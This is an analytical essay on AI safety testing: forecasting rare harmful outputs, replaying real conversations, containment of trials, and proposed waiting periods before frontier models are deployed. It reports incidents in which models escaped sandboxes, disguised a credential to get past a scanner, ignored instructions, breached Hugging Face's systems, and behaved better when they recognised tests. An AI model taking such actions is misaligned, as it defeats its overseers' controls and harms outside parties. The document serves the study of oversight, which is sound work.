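Rare outputs matter because people query language models, the AI systems that generate text, billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). Suppose a company tries a model on a million requests and sees no dangerous output. By the 3/*T* rule, this supports a claim of fewer than three dangerous outputs per million requests. At a billion requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 dangerous outputs a day. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language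 Models* (2026), events that nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

### What counts as representative use?

The designers of an automated shuttle can list the roads, weather and signs it will encounter. A general-purpose model may write a poem for one user and edit a hospital's software for the next, so nobody can list its tasks in the same way.

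Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, so sorting requests by meaning doesn't solve the problem. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests and had another model reword each one 25 times. For one request about spreading hatred of foreigners, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, compared with 19 per cent for the worst rewording.

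The mix of requests also changes over time. Researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tracked several kinds of misbehaviour and found that the rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, so changes in users' requests may not account for all of the variation.

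Deliberate misusers are even harder to represent in a trial, because they keep trying until something works. Angell and colleagues gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, 313 harmful requests. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them when it answered each request once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when it answered each 10,000 times.

The rate of successful misuse is the rate at which people try, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Hired testers can estimate that chance for their own methods, but they can't show how often strangers will try. Unlike a battery fault, misuse can also spread, because people who succeed may share what worked, which raises the chance of success after the trial ends.

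### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

In February 2025, a team mostly from the AI company Anthropic published a method for predicting failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that got a safe answer may still have had, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. Their method has four steps:

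1. Take a sample of perhaps 1,000 requests and estimate, for each, the probability *p* that the model produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where 1/*n* is the fraction of requests that score at least *ψ*.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

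The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Using the line amounts to assuming that, if the probability is written as 10^-k, k shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance. A company could therefore predict dangerous answers at full scale from a test in which every answer was safe.

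The researchers tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than that. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk.

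Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little computation. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a telltale keyword, and the forecasts were still fairly accurate.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish one failure a year from one an hour, but the method has only been tested under favourable conditions. The small and large tests drew requests from the same source, and nobody changed tactics in response to the model's answers. The large test was also never more than 1,000 times the size of the small one. At that ratio, a trial of a million requests can predict one day of use at a billion requests a day, while predicting a year would require extrapolating 365 times further. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but checking would require generating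 millions or billions of requests.

The line also can't predict a fault that lies outside the trend. CrowdStrike's software worked until a file used the 21st value, and no ranking of the earlier files would have shown that a crash was getting closer. A model could similarly fail on an unusual input unlike any request in the sample.

Angell and colleagues made the first step more efficient. They adjust a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then reduce the weight of each answer according to how much less likely the original model is to give it. This is importance sampling, the technique used to correct driving tests in which cars cut in unusually often. It works better here in one respect, because a model's own calculations provide the probability of each answer, whereas traffic engineers have to estimate how often cars cut in.

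The technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking repeatedly, and could estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it on five fairly small models, with single questions rather than long conversations. They also predicted the worst risk among new requests, but the new set was only 2.3 times the size of the old one, a much easier test than the hundredfold forecasts from 2025.

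Researchers also need a way to compare such estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The method can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which makes sense when an underestimate could lead to an unsafe release.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoided having to define representative use by selecting real ChatGPT conversations at random. They removed information that identified the users and deleted everything after a chosen message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked the replies for misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same check on real traffic to see how accurate their predictions had been. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models.

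The replay correctly predicted whether a kind of prohibited content would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, counting only kinds whose frequency changed by at least half. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The replay predicted 1.7 cases of a particular kind of cheating per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Overall, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model was about as accurate as the replay. The replay did better than that assumption mainly where behaviour had changed substantially, so it is more useful as a warning of change than as a precise forecast.

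Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the real service, such as tools that worked slightly differently. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve the copy. But the conversations came from successive versions of one product, and the researchers left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's coding tool and anyone who had attached a file. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work for a new product with different users.

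The replay also can't rule out rare misbehaviour. The researchers aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. At a billion replies a day, misbehaviour just below that threshold would occur almost 30,000 times a day.

Models sometimes recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Replaying real conversations also helps with this problem. Williams and colleagues found that models took traditional evaluations for tests much more often than they did real traffic or replayed conversations. Such recognition matters because the 3/*T* rule assumes that trial and service are alike. If a model recognises 90 per cent of a million test cases and behaves unusually well in those, only the other 100,000 are evidence about service, and the supported limit rises from 3 failures per million to 30. If it recognises them all, a longer test of the same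 kind provides no more evidence about service.

### Tasks longer than the trial

The replay checks one reply at a time, but companies increasingly give models work that lasts for hours or days. A five-day trial can't reveal a fault that appears only in the third week of a task. Running more copies doesn't help, because the fault depends on how long each copy runs, as it did with the Boeing 787's counter and the Patriot battery's clock.

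Such faults do occur in AI models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A model told on the first day never to contact customers might obey throughout a short trial but forget the instruction later in a longer run.

Few existing tests are long enough to look for this. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates each model by its "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder, a news site, reported in May 2026 that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Thirty-one take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people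 on five of those and relied mostly on estimates for the rest.

METR normally runs each task six times, so the five longest tasks provide 30 runs. If testers looked for a dangerous fault in those runs and found none, the results would support only the claim that the fault appears in fewer than 1 in 10 such runs. Even that overstates the evidence, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent tests.

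According to METR (2026), models are usually much faster than people at tasks they complete, and the time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work on its own. If a model works four times as fast as a person, a task that takes the person 40 hours takes the model ten, which fits easily into a five-day trial. Trials of tasks like this are limited by a shortage of good long tests rather than by calendar time.

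Speed helps much less when a model has to wait for something, such as suppliers' replies in a negotiation or the end of the month when keeping a company's accounts. A three-week task of this kind can finish in a 30-day trial only if it starts in the first nine days, and even then there is no time to fix a fault and repeat it. The same limit would apply to the 30 days of pre-release access that a US executive order asks some developers to give the government, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

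A company could run some copies of the model for as long as possible and forbid tasks longer than those runs after release, as an airline might do with a system whose counter overflows. This is a sensible precaution for a hosted model, but a user could still get around it by asking the model to leave notes and starting a new task where the last one stopped.

### Internal deployment as a trial

AI companies often use a model for their own work before releasing it. This internal deployment meets the definition of an in-service trial if the use is limited and somebody monitors it. The model does real tasks, some of them long, for people who want the results.

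On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described a model that, during limited internal use, behaved in ways the company's existing tests had not revealed. The model could work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced in May that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When it met a barrier, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model instead followed an instruction in the task files to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, then escaped and published its work. In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get past a scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they could miss a harmful sequence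 of steps that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

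The trial served its purpose, because real work revealed a fault that the tests had missed, and the company could still withdraw the model from everyone who had it. But the account doesn't give the number of sessions or hours, so nobody outside the company can estimate a failure rate. The retrained model is also a new version, so under Littlewood's conservative approach, only the weeks since its return count as evidence about it.

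One of the "low-severity" events shows how a record can make a system look safer than it is. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. A reviewer who graded events only by their results would record no harm, though the next such command might work.

Staff also have more access to sensitive systems than the public does, and usually less desire to misuse the model. There are far fewer of them, too. If 5,000 employees each made 100 requests a day for 30 days, the trial would include 15 million requests. A service with a billion requests a day would receive that many in about 22 minutes.

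In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described moving models from research to internal and then external deployment, with a safety review before each move. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, adds that training environments have no live internet connection. During internal deployment, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and computing infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring. After public release, the company also has to deal with large-scale misuse.

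In a staged expansion, each step changes what the model can reach as well as how many people use it. A clean record in a sandbox is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in internal use, because a test without an internet connection can't show whether the model would misuse one. Reviewers need evidence of how the model behaves with the access it is about to get, for example from a small group of employees who use it with that access first.

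OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, is safe before continuing it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the proposed guidelines include checking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that would block further progress. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

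### A trial that harmed outsiders

A trial can itself cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it.

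In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new aeroplane that crashes during a test flight and hits people who were not even passengers. The main weakness of internal trials is that keeping the public from using a model protects them only if the model can't reach them. Aircraft makers can test over the sea or empty land, but the internet has no equivalent area.

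Outsiders may also learn about such incidents late. Transformer calculated that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI then announced agreements giving four outside organisations, including METR, access to its internal models and monitoring systems. This access could make a trial's record more trustworthy, as long as the assessors are free to publish their findings.

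### How much containment does a trial need?

Containment means the barriers and controls that keep a trial from affecting anyone outside it. If containment is weak, a longer trial is more dangerous because it gives the model more time to escape.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model for 30 days, and each copy tries to leave its sandbox about once in 10,000 hours. The company should expect 72 attempts. If the containment stops 99 per cent of them, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one copy gets out. Doubling the length of the trial raises that to 76 per cent.

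To keep the chance of any escape below 1 per cent in 30 days, the containment must fail in no more than about 1 in 7,200 attempts. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 21,600 attempts without a failure, which they can stage rather than wait for the model to make. But the copies are identical, so a gap that one finds is probably open to all the others, and 21,600 similar attempts may amount to far fewer independent tests.

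Containment doesn't have to be perfect if people can stop a model after it escapes but before it causes harm. OpenAI's later system sends an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For likely violations of critical security limits, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity. IT之家 reports that a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. The process can therefore take about an hour, and the remaining barriers must prevent serious harm for at least that long.

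Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy because OpenAI had built the system after studying that incident.

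A case on 20 September is better evidence because it was new. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The monitoring worked, but the model had already reached the internet, and some kinds of harm take much less than 18 minutes.

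Within seconds, a model could delete a hospital's records or send stolen passwords to a stranger. Monitoring can only limit such damage afterwards, so the model must have no way to do either during the trial. It must also have no way to copy its own weights to a computer outside the company, because shutting down the original would leave the copy running.

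## What waiting periods have been adopted or proposed for frontier AI models?

The waiting periods adopted or proposed for frontier models range from 10 days to nine months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voluntarily follows a 14-day rule. The longer periods come from proposals for laws that no country has passed.

The rules also differ in what they delay. A company that has finished training a model can release it to the public, let its own staff use it for ordinary work, or use it to help build the next model. A rule that delays only one of these leaves the company free to do the other two.

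### Time for testers before release

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 asked developers of some frontier models to give the US government access for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary, and a developer that offers only a week still complies. An earlier draft specified 90 days, and the industry reportedly wanted 14. The government has not published the framework for implementing the order, so it is hard to judge how much testing the access will allow.

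The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, comes closer to a minimum. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the code describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most large-scale risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, an evaluation standard from 2025, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems. But this period is for evaluation and does not by itself stop a company from using the model in the meantime.

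Outside testers rarely seem to get more time than that. The same review found that METR's access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 was apparently the longest on record for a recent model. It began on 10 July, four weeks before release. METR evaluated the model for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to fix any serious problem and repeat the tests.

A delay to public release also does not reduce the risks of internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that a company's own staff could misuse a powerful model, the model could misbehave while working for them, and thieves could steal its weights. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, opposes delaying public release unless development and internal use are also delayed. Its examples include Claude Mythos, which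 Anthropic had kept from the public for at least four months. During a delay that long, a company could use the withheld model to build a stronger one.

OpenAI's safety reviews cover both internal and public deployment, but they depend on a criterion rather than a set number of days. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. The company makes these decisions itself, although a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

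### Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that US law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists this waiting period as one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and a slower overall pace at the frontier. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post about the plan, reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

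Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one, which then builds the next one faster. He thinks AI cannot yet build its own successor without people, but may be able to soon. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has adopted a two-week wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable models. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

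Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delays the model's creation rather than its use, and the delay will continue past January if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

The proposed legal wait has two aims, which call for different rules. One is to give people time to study a model before it influences the next model. Fourteen days is short for this purpose. It includes ten business days, half the figure in the EU code, and METR spent longer than that on GPT-5. A 14-day wait also can't reveal a fault that first appears in the third week of a task.

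The other aim is to limit the speed of automated development, which a waiting period can do even if nobody tests the model during it. If each generation of models could be built only with the previous one's help and took no other time to build, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Two of Anthropic's releases in autumn 2026 were 48 days apart, so a 14-day wait would probably have had little effect on that pace, while a 60-day wait might have slowed it.

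The aims also require different restrictions on companies. A waiting period for testing is most useful if it comes before any internal use that could do harm, including ordinary office work. A waiting period that serves as a speed limit needs to block only research on new models. Anthropic's rule blocks only that research, so it makes more sense as a speed limit, even though its length is better suited to a quick round of tests.

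### Wang's checkpoint rule and the nine-month lag

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a waiting period meant mainly for testing. A company could not use a checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after filing the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an auditor can later check that the model in use matches the hash the company filed.

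Wang would start at 10 days and possibly raise the wait to 90. She expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to find, such as those that arise in long tasks, in models with memory, or when many copies work together.

Her rule lets training continue during the wait. If it also blocked training, developers would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep inventing better methods they could not yet use, and might make a sudden leap when training resumed.

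The wait delays each new model by a fixed time but does not stop a company from regularly adopting new ones. Suppose the wait is 60 days and a company files a new checkpoint every 10 days. It can use nothing new for the first 60 days, but after that a 60-day-old checkpoint becomes available every 10 days. About six are waiting at any time. If testers find a serious fault in the oldest, they can check the five newer ones for it before anybody uses them, but they also have six models to examine instead of one.

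*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of tentative ideas from the AI Futures Project, proposes the longest wait. Companies would have to wait a minimum period, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This would slow development and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or make the next model loyal to itself.

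Lifland and colleagues propose the lag as an alternative to limits on how companies use their computing power. Under such limits, a company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety work that it publishes, leaving 5 per cent for everything else, including building more capable models. Auditors would check how the company divides its computing power instead of measuring the lag.

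The table sets these measures side by side. For the proposals, the last column gives what would happen if a legislature adopted them.

| Measure | What it blocks | Length | When the clock starts | Who can extend or waive it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, but developers may give the government access before release | At most 30 days | When access begins | The developer can decline | No |
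| EU code of practice | Nothing by itself; the figure is time for evaluators | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | When evaluation begins | The wording ("most") leaves room for exceptions | The code is voluntary |
| OpenAI's safety reviews | The move to internal or public deployment | No set number of days | Not applicable | OpenAI, with possible oversight by a board committee | Company policy |
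| Anthropic's rule | Research on more capable models | 14 days | End of training | Anthropic | Company policy |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a new frontier model to improve future ones | 60 to 90 days | Presumably the end of training | A qualified agency could extend it | Yes |
| Wang's proposal | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | When the company files the hash | An auditor could waive it in an emergency | Yes |
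| AI Futures Project's lag | AI research with newer models | Perhaps nine months | End of training | The permitted capability could rise over time | Yes |

### Ways around a wait

A company could avoid some of these waits by making many small updates. If a rule applies only when a new model scores five points higher than its predecessor on a capability index, a company that adds one point a month would never trigger a wait. Wang's design prevents this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so the fifth update would trigger a new one. The developer first judges whether a model is covered and is penalised if it is wrong. A company would still have some reason to test capabilities half-heartedly, because a gain it fails to measure does not trigger a wait.

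Fingerprints are precise, but they can make the rule too strict. Any repair that changes the weights produces a new checkpoint and restarts the wait. If testers find a moderate fault on day 50 of a 60-day wait and engineers repair it that day, the corrected model will not be available until day 110. Managers might prefer to use the faulty model on day 60 and watch it carefully.

The fingerprint also leaves out much of what determines a model's behaviour. A company could test a single copy without internet access, wait the required time, then connect a thousand copies to the internet and give them a shared memory. The weights and their hash would not change. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had similar trouble when changes to data and settings bypassed their staged releases.

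When a waiting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Wang considers starting it at the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the model the company eventually uses. Under the first option, a company could file a checkpoint on day 10 of a 100-day training run and complete a 60-day wait on day 70, a month before the finished model existed. She prefers a separate waiting period for each checkpoint. Anthropic's waiting period starts after training, but modern training has several stages and the company decides which is the last.

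Even a strict waiting period permits training and testing, so Wang's rule would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaching Hugging Face during a test or from reaching the internet during training in September. It would have applied to the model that published its work on GitHub during internal use, but unless someone had found the problem during the wait, it would only have postponed that incident.

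Training can also produce useful work. Developers train models partly by having them attempt programming and research tasks. If a company set its own unsolved research problems as training tasks and kept the best answers, the model would be helping to build its successor before its waiting period had started. An auditor would have to check what the company did with the answers as well as who used the model.

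Anthropic's exemption for safety work is harder to police. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar five to seven days. Two such projects would fit into a 14-day wait, which is a good reason to allow them. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities.

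Wang allows only safety testing, which is easier to check. But a company with an excellent new model could not use it to fix weaknesses in its own security until the wait was over.

Her emergency exception is similarly narrow. The auditor may authorise one named checkpoint to respond to one specific incident, for instance when a harmful model is already doing damage and a newly trained one could counter it. A standards body or the legislature must then confirm or revoke the decision by a deadline, which would have to be short because a model can do a lot in a week. Unlike a general exemption for urgent work, the exception would not cover a company responding to a competitor's product launch.

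A law like Amodei's would also have to cover use by other companies. If it only barred developers from using their own new models, two companies could release models on the same day and each use the other's for research.

### How much would a wait slow AI down?

According to one modelled estimate, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to every new generation of models. It is less than the wait multiplied by the number of generations because the company can keep working with its older model.

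Suppose the next step in research would take 100 days with the old model and 50 with the new one, which works twice as fast. With a 60-day wait, the old model does 60 days of work, and the new model does the remaining 40 days' worth in 20. The step takes 80 days in total, so the wait delays it by 30 days, half the length of the wait. A 14-day wait would delay it by 7 days.

More generally, if a new model is *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *L* days adds *L*(1 − 1/*s*) days to each step, as long as the old model could not finish the step during the wait. With *s* = 2, a 60-day wait would add 120 days over four steps and a 14-day wait would add 28, close to the modelled figures.

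The estimate gives 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting for the shorter period and 2.1 for the longer. The simple calculation also gives less delay per day for longer waits if the steps become very short near the end. Suppose the old model could finish a late step in 40 days and the new one in 20. The company would finish the step with the old model before a 60-day wait ended, so the rule would delay it by 20 days, rather than the 30 days it would add to a longer step. A 14-day wait would still delay it by 7 days.

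The result depends heavily on *s*, which nobody knows for future models. If each new model makes research only 10 per cent faster, a 60-day wait adds about 5 days to each step. If each makes it ten times faster, the wait adds 54 days, provided the step is long enough. Any such estimate also depends on assumptions about how many generations remain, whether companies comply, and whether research is limited by a shortage of ideas or of chips. If chips are the limit, a faster research assistant matters less, and so does a delay in using it.

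For the models of late 2026, the effect would probably be small. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure compares AI help with none, but a company that waits loses only its newest model's advantage over the previous one. If the previous model had already made research 1.6 times as fast and the new one makes it twice as fast, *s* is 1.25. A 60-day wait would then set the company back 12 days per step, and a 14-day wait about 3.

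This is attractive in a speed limit because it constrains a company little while its models improve gradually and much more if they begin to improve very quickly, which is the case that worries Amodei. The limit doesn't require anyone to predict when that will happen.

### Is it long enough?

Critics who fear superintelligence consider the waits too short. They include Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, and the AI Futures Project, whose suggested lag is about three times Amodei's upper figure. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The modelled delays of 126 and 37 days are about a third and a tenth of one year. If he is right about how much time safety research needs, his legal wait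 would provide only part of it and Anthropic's rule very little.

Others reject waiting periods altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely.

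AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause in developing better frontier AI methods until companies' security and alignment are ready. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. He also warns that if developers delay deploying a very powerful model, it might well leak or be stolen.

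That warning applies to every wait that begins after training. The model already exists, so a longer wait gives people more time to steal it. A 90-day wait at a company with poor security could be more dangerous than a 14-day one. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining avoids this problem because there are no new weights to steal. The company says it used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is some evidence that a delay can be useful, although the number doesn't show how many of those issues were serious.

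### Who controls the clock?

Outsiders cannot easily verify that a company has waited. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates of its pretraining. Some delay probably did happen, because the company had already mentioned one of more than a month in a share-sale document filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences. No comparable document supports the 14-day rule, though METR, which began an independent assessment of Anthropic's models and safety practices in October, might be able to check it. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says AI companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

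A legal wait would shift control to the government, and an agency that could extend the wait without limit could favour one company over another or demand concessions in return for approval. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

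A fixed waiting period gives officials less power than most alternatives because anyone can check whether 60 days have passed. Lifland and colleagues think that a limit on each company's assessed risk would be the best system if done well, but that it would be less robust to a malicious or incompetent government because risk assessment is subjective. The power to extend the period in Amodei's proposal gives up some of the advantage of a fixed period in exchange for flexibility, for example when testers find a serious fault on day 59.

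Le Pogam also says that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let incumbents shut out newcomers. This is a reasonable concern about compulsory audits and risk assessments, which cost money whatever a company's size. It applies less to the wait itself, because a wait only for models that advance the frontier would affect the leading companies most. A small company whose model only caught up with theirs could start using it at once. Newcomers would be at greater risk if the threshold stayed fixed while ordinary models improved, because small companies' models would eventually cross it too.

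### Rivals and China

A company that waits alone may lose its lead. In Freedom Bunker's account, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This competition may explain why Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself while asking Congress to impose at least 60 on everyone. Companies cannot simply agree on a longer wait among themselves because, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

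A national law would remove the disadvantage among American companies, but they would still be at a disadvantage against Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-day rule delayed American companies by 126 days and didn't delay Chinese companies, the Americans would lose about a third of a 12-month lead or more than two thirds of a six-month lead.

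Chinese companies would probably slow down too. Lifland and colleagues argue that these companies learn from American models by distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and can also steal models and research methods. If the American models were less capable, there would be less to copy. Suppose half of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader. A 126-day delay for the leader would then delay the follower by roughly 63 days, so the lead would shrink by roughly 63 days instead of 126.

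The figure of one-half is invented, and the disagreement is mainly about the true share. That share could be high for companies that depend on American models and low for those with strong research of their own. It could also fall during a long American delay, since a company with less to copy has more reason to develop its own methods.

Lifland and colleagues' argument works best when a wait delays everything a follower could copy. Amodei's wait would block only the use of a new model to improve later ones, so a company could still sell access to it. A Chinese competitor could begin distilling the model on the day of its release, while the American company that built it would still have weeks to wait before using it to improve its own later models. Amodei wants restrictions on unauthorised distillation, better protection against theft and tighter controls on chip exports, which would reduce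 the competitor's advantage if they worked.

An international wait would solve more of the problem than an American one. Lifland and colleagues recommend moving from American to international limits as soon as feasible. Each government would then need a way to confirm that the other's companies had filed every checkpoint, because a fingerprint can only identify a model that somebody has declared.
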